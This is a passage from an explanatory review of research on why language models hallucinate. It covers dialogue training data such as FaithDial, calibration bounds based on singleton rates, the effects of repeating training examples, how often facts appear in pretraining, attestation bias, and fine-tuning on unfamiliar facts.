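Dziri and colleagues trained several models on the original conversations and on FaithDial, and had three people judge each of 200 replies per model. They also tested how well T5 did on the unedited datasets after training on FaithDial. The table gives the percentage of replies the judges considered hallucinated. The unedited training data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, except in the rows for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where it came from the same dataset as the test.

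| Model | Test conversations | Trained on unedited data | Trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| T5 with control codes | FaithDial | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 42.5% | 24.2% |
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| T5 | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% |
| T5 | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |

Control codes are extra input tokens that steer a model towards objective replies supported by the snippet. Loss truncation ignores the training replies that the model gives the lowest probability, on the theory that many are noise.

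All the differences are too large to be sampling error, and the models trained on FaithDial had about a third as much training data. The results on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG are the most persuasive, because a model normally does better on a dataset when it has trained on similar examples. Here, models trained on the dataset's own conversations were less faithful than models trained on edited conversations from elsewhere.

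Only automatic scores are available for GPT-2, DialoGPT and DoHA. The FaithDial-trained critic, which misses most hallucinations in such replies, showed enormous improvements. Q², a metric based on questions and answers, was not trained on FaithDial. Its main score rose from 51.4 to 69.8 for GPT-2, but only from 75.2 to 79.5 for T5. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q² misses partial hallucinations, which would make the T5 trained on unedited data look better than it was. All six models improved on Q², but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the metric used.

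Judges rated T5's faithful replies as more engaging and more cooperative when it was trained on FaithDial. On a scale from 1 to 4, engagement rose from 1.72 to 2.33 and cooperativeness from 2.97 to 3.63. Results were less consistent on the other two datasets. T5 trained on FaithDial was less engaging and less cooperative on TopicalChat, and more engaging but less cooperative on CMU-DoG.

In another experiment, the team trained T5 on the unedited conversations first and on FaithDial afterwards. The judges found hallucinations in 20.9% of its replies, about the same as for the model trained on FaithDial alone. The earlier training on unsupported replies evidently didn't raise the final hallucination rate, which fits the idea that a model imitates whatever it was most recently trained to write.

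The change is easiest to see when the snippet does not answer the question. When asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, a model trained on the original data replied that it was a nurse and found hospital work tiring. A model trained on FaithDial replied that it was a bot and explained what paramedics do. The best FaithDial model responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations. This comparison isolates the effect of the data less well than the others because the FaithDial model was also trained to distinguish faithful replies from deliberately corrupted ones.

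### What else the editing changed

FaithDial comes closest to a causal test of the view that conversation datasets teach models to make things up, but its editors changed more than whether the snippet supported the wizard's replies. They also gave the wizard a new identity as a bot, banned copying, added follow-up questions and made some of the other speaker's messages easier to answer. A model could produce fewer unsupported replies just by learning to stop talking about itself. That would still be an effect of the training data, but it would be little evidence that the model had learned to consult the snippet.

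Loss truncation, which ignores the training replies that the model predicts least well, partly addresses this worry because it lowered T5's rate from 55.8% to 42.5% without any editing. But those replies may also differ in style from the rest, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of support either.

A model that only imitated its training data would also hallucinate less often than the judges found. In the 500-reply check, 5.6% of the edited replies were hallucinated, while T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies. Different people judged the two samples, so stricter judging may explain some of this fourfold gap. But in the 2022 audit, most models also strayed from their snippets more often than the people whose replies they were trained on. On CMU-DoG, nearly half of the FaithDial-trained model's replies were still unsupported.

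Another difficulty is that unsupported replies may be true, and the auditors did not check. One wizard, given a snippet about science fiction, recommended the television series *Fringe* as a look at the dangers of scientific innovation. The snippet did not support this recommendation, but it is a good one. The finding that 62% of replies are unsupported therefore does not mean that 62% contain errors.

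Personal remarks are also a normal part of conversation, so it seems unfair to call a crowdworker's honest account of a day at the beach a hallucination. It becomes a problem when developers train a program that has never been to a beach to imitate it. The same can happen with facts. A person who adds a fact from memory usually knows it, but a model trained to write similar replies may lack that knowledge. It may learn to add plausible details whether or not it knows the facts.

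### Training data in 2025 and 2026

This last problem does not depend on snippets or chit-chat, so it could affect today's assistants too. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked for it in OASST1, a collection of crowdsourced conversations between people and an imagined assistant. They split each training reply into claims and tested whether the pretrained model Qwen 3 4B could recall them. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About a fifth of the factual claims that Qwen would have been trained to write failed this test.

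Becker and colleagues then trained versions of the model on replies with different shares of known claims. Each version had the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. They asked the models for biographies of 500 people and automatically checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
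|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is a cleaner comparison than FaithDial because the style of the replies stays much the same, although their length does not. It also measures whether claims are true rather than whether a supplied text supports them. The model trained only on known claims was more accurate largely because it declined to answer far more often, even though all three versions had seen the same number of refusals. Unknown claims in the training replies seem to have taught the other two to answer rather than decline. Training on half as many known claims reduced accuracy almost as much as training on none, which suggests that a dataset can teach this habit even if unknown claims are not the majority. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one dataset.

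Becker and colleagues also cite recent evidence on faithfulness itself, from 2025 work by David Thulke, one of their co-authors, and others on models that answer from retrieved documents. Removing training examples that were unfaithful to the documents made the models more faithful. Like FaithDial, this links unsupported training replies to unsupported output, though here nobody rewrote the replies.

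Many training replies now come from other models rather than crowdworkers, and these replies contain errors too. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) examines a small model that answers questions about degrees and scholarships, trained on answers written by Google's Gemini. All four types of error in the model's output also appeared in its training data. For example, the model described a nonexistent Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, and the training data described a nonexistent data science degree at Harvard Medical School. The dataset account would predict this match, but retraining the model on corrected answers would be a stronger test.

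Some developers now check for such errors routinely. *Mimir* (2026), which introduces a small language model, reports that existing instruction datasets often contain factually incorrect answers. The model's developers check each conversation, then keep it, regenerate any flawed answers or discard the conversation.

Training data that contains no invented facts can also make a model less faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines faithfulness to the user's task, which a model lacks if it silently does something other than what the user asked. Removing safety examples from the later stages of training improved this kind of faithfulness overall but slightly reduced it on tasks that tested capability.

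Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this applies to leading assistants, because companies keep their training data private. Becker and colleagues could not obtain the data mixture even for Qwen 3 Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. In biographies, 60.5% of that fully trained assistant's claims were supported, a higher share than for any version they trained on OASST1, so the rest of its training evidently helped.

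Cleaning the replies does not remove most of the errors either. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen only on claims that it appeared to have learned already, 48.2% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were still unsupported. It is hard to explain those unsupported claims as imitation of people who had information the model lacked.

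## The view that next-word prediction forces guesses about rare facts

Even a model trained on perfectly accurate text will face questions the text did not answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala argue that good next-word prediction then leads to falsehoods, at a rate one can estimate from the training data. If they are right, cleaning the training data can't remove all of a model's errors, because some come from gaps in the data.

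Their example is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People post many sentences like this, so a good predictor has to give some probability to lunches that are not in its training data. This is useful on a phone keyboard, where "sandwich" is a sensible suggestion after "tuna" and the person typing knows whether it is right. But when a model writes the whole sentence by drawing words from the same probabilities, nobody who knows the facts is checking the words. The model produces a plausible person, restaurant and day, and the combination is almost certainly false.

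### Estimating what the data leaves out

The theory needs a measure of how many facts are missing from the training data. It uses the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose ten documents each state one person's birthday:

| Person | Documents that state the birthday |
|---|---|
| Ada | 3 |
| Ben | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 |
| Dev | 1 |
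| Eva | 1 |
| Femi | 1 |

Three of the ten documents contain a birthday that appears nowhere else. These birthdays are singleton facts, so the singleton rate is 30%. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next document from the same source has a 30% chance of containing a birthday not in the table.

This is reasonable because we can treat each of the ten documents in turn as if it were new and compare it with the other nine. Only the documents about Dev, Eva and Femi add a birthday that the others lack, so a new birthday appears three times out of ten, which is a fair guide to the eleventh document. The estimate is crude with ten documents, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of documents.

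A model could memorise a singleton such as Dev's birthday, because it is in the data. A high singleton rate matters because it suggests that many other birthdays are missing from the data, and the theory predicts errors about those.

Even a collection as large as the web can contain many singletons. Developers remove duplicate documents before training, and in many kinds of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays steady as the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala give the minutes of public meetings as a likely source of facts that nobody repeats.

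### The 2023 bound

Kalai and Vempala proved that, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the singleton rate, $|F|$ is the number of true statements of the relevant kind and $|H|$ is the number of plausible false ones. The last term is only 0.007 for a million documents. The third term is also tiny for statements about what people ate for lunch, because the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. That leaves roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, whatever the model's architecture or training method.

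A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models. A model is calibrated if, for every group of statements it generates with about the same probability, statements from that group appear in real text as often as the model generates them. The definition applies to facts rather than tokens because there are many ways to word the same fact.

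The argument is that if 30% of the facts in new text would be absent from the training data, a calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements absent from that data. The model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which greatly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple, nearly calibrated model that repeats facts from its training data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

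The bound is much weaker when a question has fewer wrong answers. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound therefore gives no information about birthdays unless the singleton rate is above 82%.

### Turning a writer into a judge

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues proved a bound that does work for birthdays. It also covers models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". Their method is to show that a calibrated model can't write valid text reliably unless it can also tell valid text from invalid text. The version without prompts has four steps:

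1. Divide all plausible outputs into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Assume that the training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains only valid outputs.
2. Set a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$.
3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives an output $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ greater than $1/|E|$, label $x$ valid. Otherwise label it an error. The threshold $1/|E|$ is the chance of picking any particular error at random.
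4. Compare the share of test items that the judge gets wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, with the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, $\text{err}$.

The result is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the total that $p$ gives to the same outputs.

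The factor of two comes from comparing the test with the model's own writing. A false statement that the judge accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, over twice as much.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up a share $q$ of the training text, and so $q/2$ of the test. If the model is calibrated, it also gives outputs below the threshold a total probability of about $q$. Valid outputs account for very little of this, at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be the probability of errors.

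The version with prompts works the same way, and its arithmetic can be checked with a single birthday. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and people who write about it always give a date. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong about the valid half of the test and right about the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No answer is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the remaining term is 2/364. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

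### From one birthday to all of them

To extend this to a whole population, Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's birthday is random and unrelated to anyone else's. Training can't depend on birthdays missing from the data, so the result is the same if those dates are drawn after training. By then the judge's decisions are fixed, and on average it gets half of the test items about unseen birthdays wrong. The factor of two cancels the half, so the error rate is at least about equal to the probability that a question's answer was missing from the training data. The singleton rate estimates this probability.

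The full bound, again with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $sr$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For example, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a dataset, a model pretrained on it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

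That figure leaves out the smaller terms. With perfect calibration and a billion training examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 19%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the third term alone subtracts 12 percentage points. The true minimum is probably closer to 20% even with a million examples, since much of the third term is a safety margin needed for the proof.

Models would make these errors more often about some facts than others. Many documents give Einstein's birthday, and models seldom get it wrong. The same goes for the capitals of countries, where the singleton rate is about zero, so the bound implies almost no errors. By contrast, someone's dates of birth and death may appear only once, in a newspaper obituary.

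Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem either. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data. When asked about anyone else, it answers "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer follows the question in real text, and otherwise picks a date at random. It therefore gives a date as often as people do, but it is guessing, whereas people who write down a birthday usually know it.

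### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Researchers can't easily change how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (published in PNAS in February 2026), Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built small datasets in which they controlled how often each fact was repeated.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. The training data was a set of film facts from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 facts, drawn with repetition, and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

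The theory predicts this direction, but the test isn't very demanding. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound allows a hallucination rate of 50% only if miscalibration is large, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied a good deal between models, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Some of the rise may come from the number of different facts rather than from missing facts. A sample of 10,000 contains 10,000 different facts if each appears only once, but at most 5,000 if each appears at least twice. A bigram model chooses the year after seeing only the genre, so it easily combines parts of different films, and more films give it more parts to combine.

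### Reducing hallucination by repeating examples

The bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so making a model less calibrated could allow it to hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those facts and less likely to produce anything else. In some of the bigram models, adding one extra count for each of 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate.

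Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, home town, college, job and other details. The best-known result comes from the smallest model, T5-small, trained on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model still completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" about as accurately as before. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed high.

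The benefit was much smaller for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucination rates by 8–10%, but repeating them late made hallucination worse. Doing both had little or no effect on any of the models.

Miao and Kearns also state that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of the 8 configurations they tried. However, the significance tests they describe compare the distribution of miscalibration before and after repetition, not the hallucination rates. The tests show that repetition changed the models' confidence, but they are weak evidence that hallucination fell reliably.

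Even so, the results are a reason to question the usual practice of removing duplicates. But repetition may make a model keep bringing up the repeated facts, and nobody knows whether it also makes models worse at learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely confirming their theory, though Kalai and Vempala were its reviewers.

### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

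A statement missing from the training data can also be a discovery. Kalai and Vempala's theory makes this very unlikely, because it assumes that nearly all unseen statements are false and that each is equally likely to be true. In science, however, some untested ideas are much more promising than others.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, change the theory to allow for this by adding a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. When a model generates statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must lie between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so the model can't make discoveries there without also making errors. If every candidate has a 20% chance of being true, for example,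 the model makes on average one discovery for every four hallucinations.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model had to give a material's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, the material's properties and the arrangement of its atoms with their identities removed. They fine-tuned versions of the model on datasets of equal size in which 0% to 100% of the examples were singletons, meaning that no other example had the same combination of elements.

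On new materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, a higher singleton rate led the model to produce more formulas that had not appeared in training. As the theory predicts, both correct formulas (discoveries) and incorrect ones (hallucinations) increased.

The result was different for materials that entered the database later. Whatever the singleton rate, 98% to 99% of the formulas the model produced for these materials were unseen, so that share could hardly rise. A higher singleton rate instead meant that more of the unseen formulas were discoveries rather than hallucinations. With 16 attempts at each material, the model found the right formula for 21.3% of the materials when it had trained on no singletons and 27.8% when it had trained only on singletons. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the different result to a change in the mix of elements, which puts the later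 materials outside the distribution that the theorem covers.

They also ruled out the number of different combinations as the whole explanation. When every training set of 10,000 examples had 5,000 combinations of elements, discoveries still rose as the singleton rate went from 0% to 40%. They did not report hallucinations for this comparison, so it doesn't settle whether the number of combinations fully explains the bigram models' results.

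Repetition had a mixed effect here too, helping when the data had few singletons and hurting when it had many. When the model went through the data three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened as the singleton rate rose, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared. A developer who wants a reliable source of known facts might therefore choose different training data from one who wants new ideas.

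### Which errors the theory explains

The theorems apply only to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They don't apply to whether 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule from other numbers and there is no statistical reason for it to get the answer wrong. Many real facts are somewhere in between. For example, some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model that learns such habits can do better than the bound suggests.

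Invented references are harder to explain. They remain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, and in 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that a chatbot had made up. But authors want people to notice their work, so a paper's title usually appears on their web pages, in indexes and in other papers, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theory gives no reason for models to invent references. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, a problem that a database built from the same training text would not have.

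Kalai and colleagues can fit such failures into the 2026 framework, because a model that stores facts badly will also be bad at classifying statements as valid or invalid. The same applies to counting letters, which is difficult for a model that processes text as tokens. But this part of the theory does not predict how often such errors will happen unless someone first measures how badly the model classifies statements.

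The theory also explains little about replies that stray from a supplied document, which the 2022 audit of conversation datasets counted. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why these must occur, since a system could check each reply against the document and discard those that fail. If a model adds a false claim from memory, the theory may help explain why the claim is false, but not why the model added it.

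### Whether models are calibrated

Both theorems also depend on calibration. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect it after pretraining. Suppose a model gives too little total probability to outputs above the threshold. Multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities so that they sum to 1, would lower the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives those outputs too much, multiplying by a number slightly below 1 would lower the loss. The rate at which the loss changes equals $\delta$, so $\delta$ should be close to zero for a model that can make such adjustments and has been trained to a minimum of the loss.

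This requirement is easy to meet, since even a model that gives every possible output the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, without having learned anything about language. The bound therefore covers a wide range of pretrained models, including very good ones.

The argument does not hold in the same way for assistants, because they go through further training. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose later training reduced hallucination but made the model less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam. These results fit the theory, although calibration on an exam differs from calibration over the facts in freely written text.

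### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

The theorem in the 2023 paper rules out only a model that is both calibrated and free of errors, although the paper's title makes hallucination sound unavoidable. In their 2025 summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

The single unseen birthday shows how this fits the mathematics. As before, assume that people who write about this birthday always give a date.

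| The model's behaviour | Miscalibration ($\delta$) | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it declines questions that real text would answer. A model that always gives the same wrong date is also badly calibrated. Miscalibration therefore allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that it will, so developers have to move the model away from its training text in a way that reduces errors.

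A model can decline to guess without becoming much less useful. Suppose it remembers every birthday in its training data, and 20% of the questions are about people whose birthdays were missing. If it declines those questions and answers the rest, it gets 80% right and none wrong. If it guesses instead, one guess in 365 is correct, so its accuracy rises by only 0.05 percentage points and nearly 20% of its answers are false.

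In practice, the model also has to detect which facts it lacks. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities, its internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions. This suggests that models often have some of the information they need to abstain, though Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are usually scored discourages abstaining.

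## How memorised text and unfamiliar training examples mislead a model

The singleton bound concerns facts missing from the training data, but models also get many facts in the data wrong, especially those that appear only a few times. Frequent exposure causes errors too, because models tend to treat a familiar statement as supported by a text even when it is not. Even fine-tuning on true facts can cause errors if those facts are new to the model.

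### How often a fact appears in pretraining

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

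The document count is rough. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the full answer and another 27% contained something relevant. People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did models that received the right Wikipedia paragraph, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder.

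To test whether this correlation is causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model had also done badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Deleting a random 30% of the documents would have been a useful control, but the size of the drop on well-documented questions makes a causal effect likely.

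Newer studies with open training data find the same correlation. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, examined nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million public web documents. They searched for documents containing each answer and used another language model to confirm that these documents answered the question. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents gave the answer as when one to five did. On two question sets, one of these models correctly answered 19.6% and 11.4% of the questions with supporting documents, but only 0.8% and 1.5% of those for which the search found none.

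Frequency made no difference to the smallest nanochat models, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity to memorise. But these models answered only about 2% of questions correctly even when the prompt included a training passage with the answer, so they may have been unable to do the task at all.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, another open model, during its training. At every stage examined, the model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact appeared often in the training data. This link emerged early and grew stronger as training continued.

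Frequency may also help explain why models invent references to papers, a question Kalai and Vempala's theory left open. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. The number of weights in the model and how common the topic was in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a family. The researchers suggest that a common topic leaves a stronger signal in the weights, while a larger model has less noise to obscure it. This fits Kalai and Vempala's guess about limited capacity, but the evidence is still a correlation, since nobody retrained a model with more or fewer papers on a topic.

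### Familiar conclusions that do not follow

Frequent exposure to a fact in training helps a model recall it, but can make the model worse at judging what a text supports. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first (the premise) entailed the second (the hypothesis). Deciding whether a snippet supports a reply requires the same judgement.

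McKenna and colleagues paired the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas, which the premise entails. They then replaced the premise with a randomly chosen one about the same names, that Bush resided in Texas. Someone can live in Texas without being a politician, so the new premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that relies on what it has read about Bush may still answer that it does.

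McKenna and colleagues also asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. They called a hypothesis attested if the model answered "true", which they took as a sign that the statement had appeared in its training data. With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered yes for 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. They call this the attestation bias. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

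Replacing the premise is an intervention, and it shows that models often predict entailment without good grounds. But the attested and unattested hypotheses are different statements, so comparing them shows only a correlation. A second experiment came closer to changing familiarity alone by swapping the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other place and food. The table shows the percentage of genuine entailments that each model correctly identified.

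| Names in both statements | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare real names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common real names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

A model that reasoned only from the wording would score the same in every row, but all three models did worst or nearly worst with common names in unfamiliar combinations. Some of the new sentences were odd, such as one about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. This oddness may have lowered the scores, which would be an effect of general knowledge rather than of memorised sentences.

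The second bias is to predict entailment whenever the premise is worded less commonly than the hypothesis. A model can do fairly well this way because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as sprinting entails running. The rule correctly predicts that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol" and that the reverse does not hold, but it ignores what the words mean.

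To isolate this relative-frequency bias, McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholder names, so that the models could use neither a valid inference nor a familiar fact. The three models gave wrong yes answers 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise was the rarer statement. The team estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books and did not vary them in training, so this result is correlational too.

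LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so fine-tuning can't have caused their biases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on attestation gives the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. In an example of the second kind, "Google owns YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" are both true, but owning a company does not entail having bought it.

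McKenna and colleagues warn that a chatbot given a company's rulebook might answer from text in its training data instead. This is plausible, but their experiments tested whether models could judge if one statement follows from another, not the models' replies in conversation.

### Memory and context in newer models

Those three models are long out of date. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions for each. They made ten altered versions of every article, with invented people and places and new dates and numbers. The alterations preserved the logic of the text. For example, the numbers of dead and injured in an accident still added up to the total.

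All nine models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on reasoning questions where changing the names or numbers also changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model across all the questions, but its accuracy still fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Each altered question has the same structure as its original, so these drops are good evidence that familiar content makes the task easier.

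The results on the altered articles are weaker evidence that models answer from memory instead of from the text. If they did, many of their wrong answers should have matched the real-world answers, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Invented names may also be harder to track for reasons unrelated to stored facts.

In three of the models, accuracy fell until Tighidet and colleagues had replaced about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced more. A half-altered article contains false statements about real people and places, which conflict with what the model has memorised, whereas a fully invented article has little in it that the model could remember. This may be why common names were so unhelpful in the 2023 experiments.

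The benchmark also includes questions that the article doesn't answer, where the model should decline. On reasoning questions of this kind, the effect of switching to invented names ranged from a 5.5-point fall in the rate of correct refusals to a 4.2-point rise. These results don't clearly support Tighidet and colleagues' suggestion that having facts to fall back on makes models more likely to answer such questions when the article is about something real.

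Models can also follow a familiar association when they have the knowledge to reject it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Missing knowledge cannot explain many of these errors, because the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

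A more everyday example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem in which the model favours the association that was more frequent in pretraining. However, the theorem assumes that the details of the prompt do not change how plausible the two candidates are relative to each other, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments show that models neglect decisive details, but they don't vary the training data, so the role of frequency is still a conjecture.

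### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the pretrained model cannot recall, as Becker and colleagues found in OASST1. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had already studied what learning such facts does to a model's existing knowledge. They used Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S and 12 kinds of short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

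They first had to find out what the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with a different set of four answered examples. From every prompt they took the model's greedy answer and 16 answers drawn at random. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
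| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Next, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. Every training answer was correct. The test questions were about other facts, which the model could only have learned in pretraining, so they treated a drop in accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

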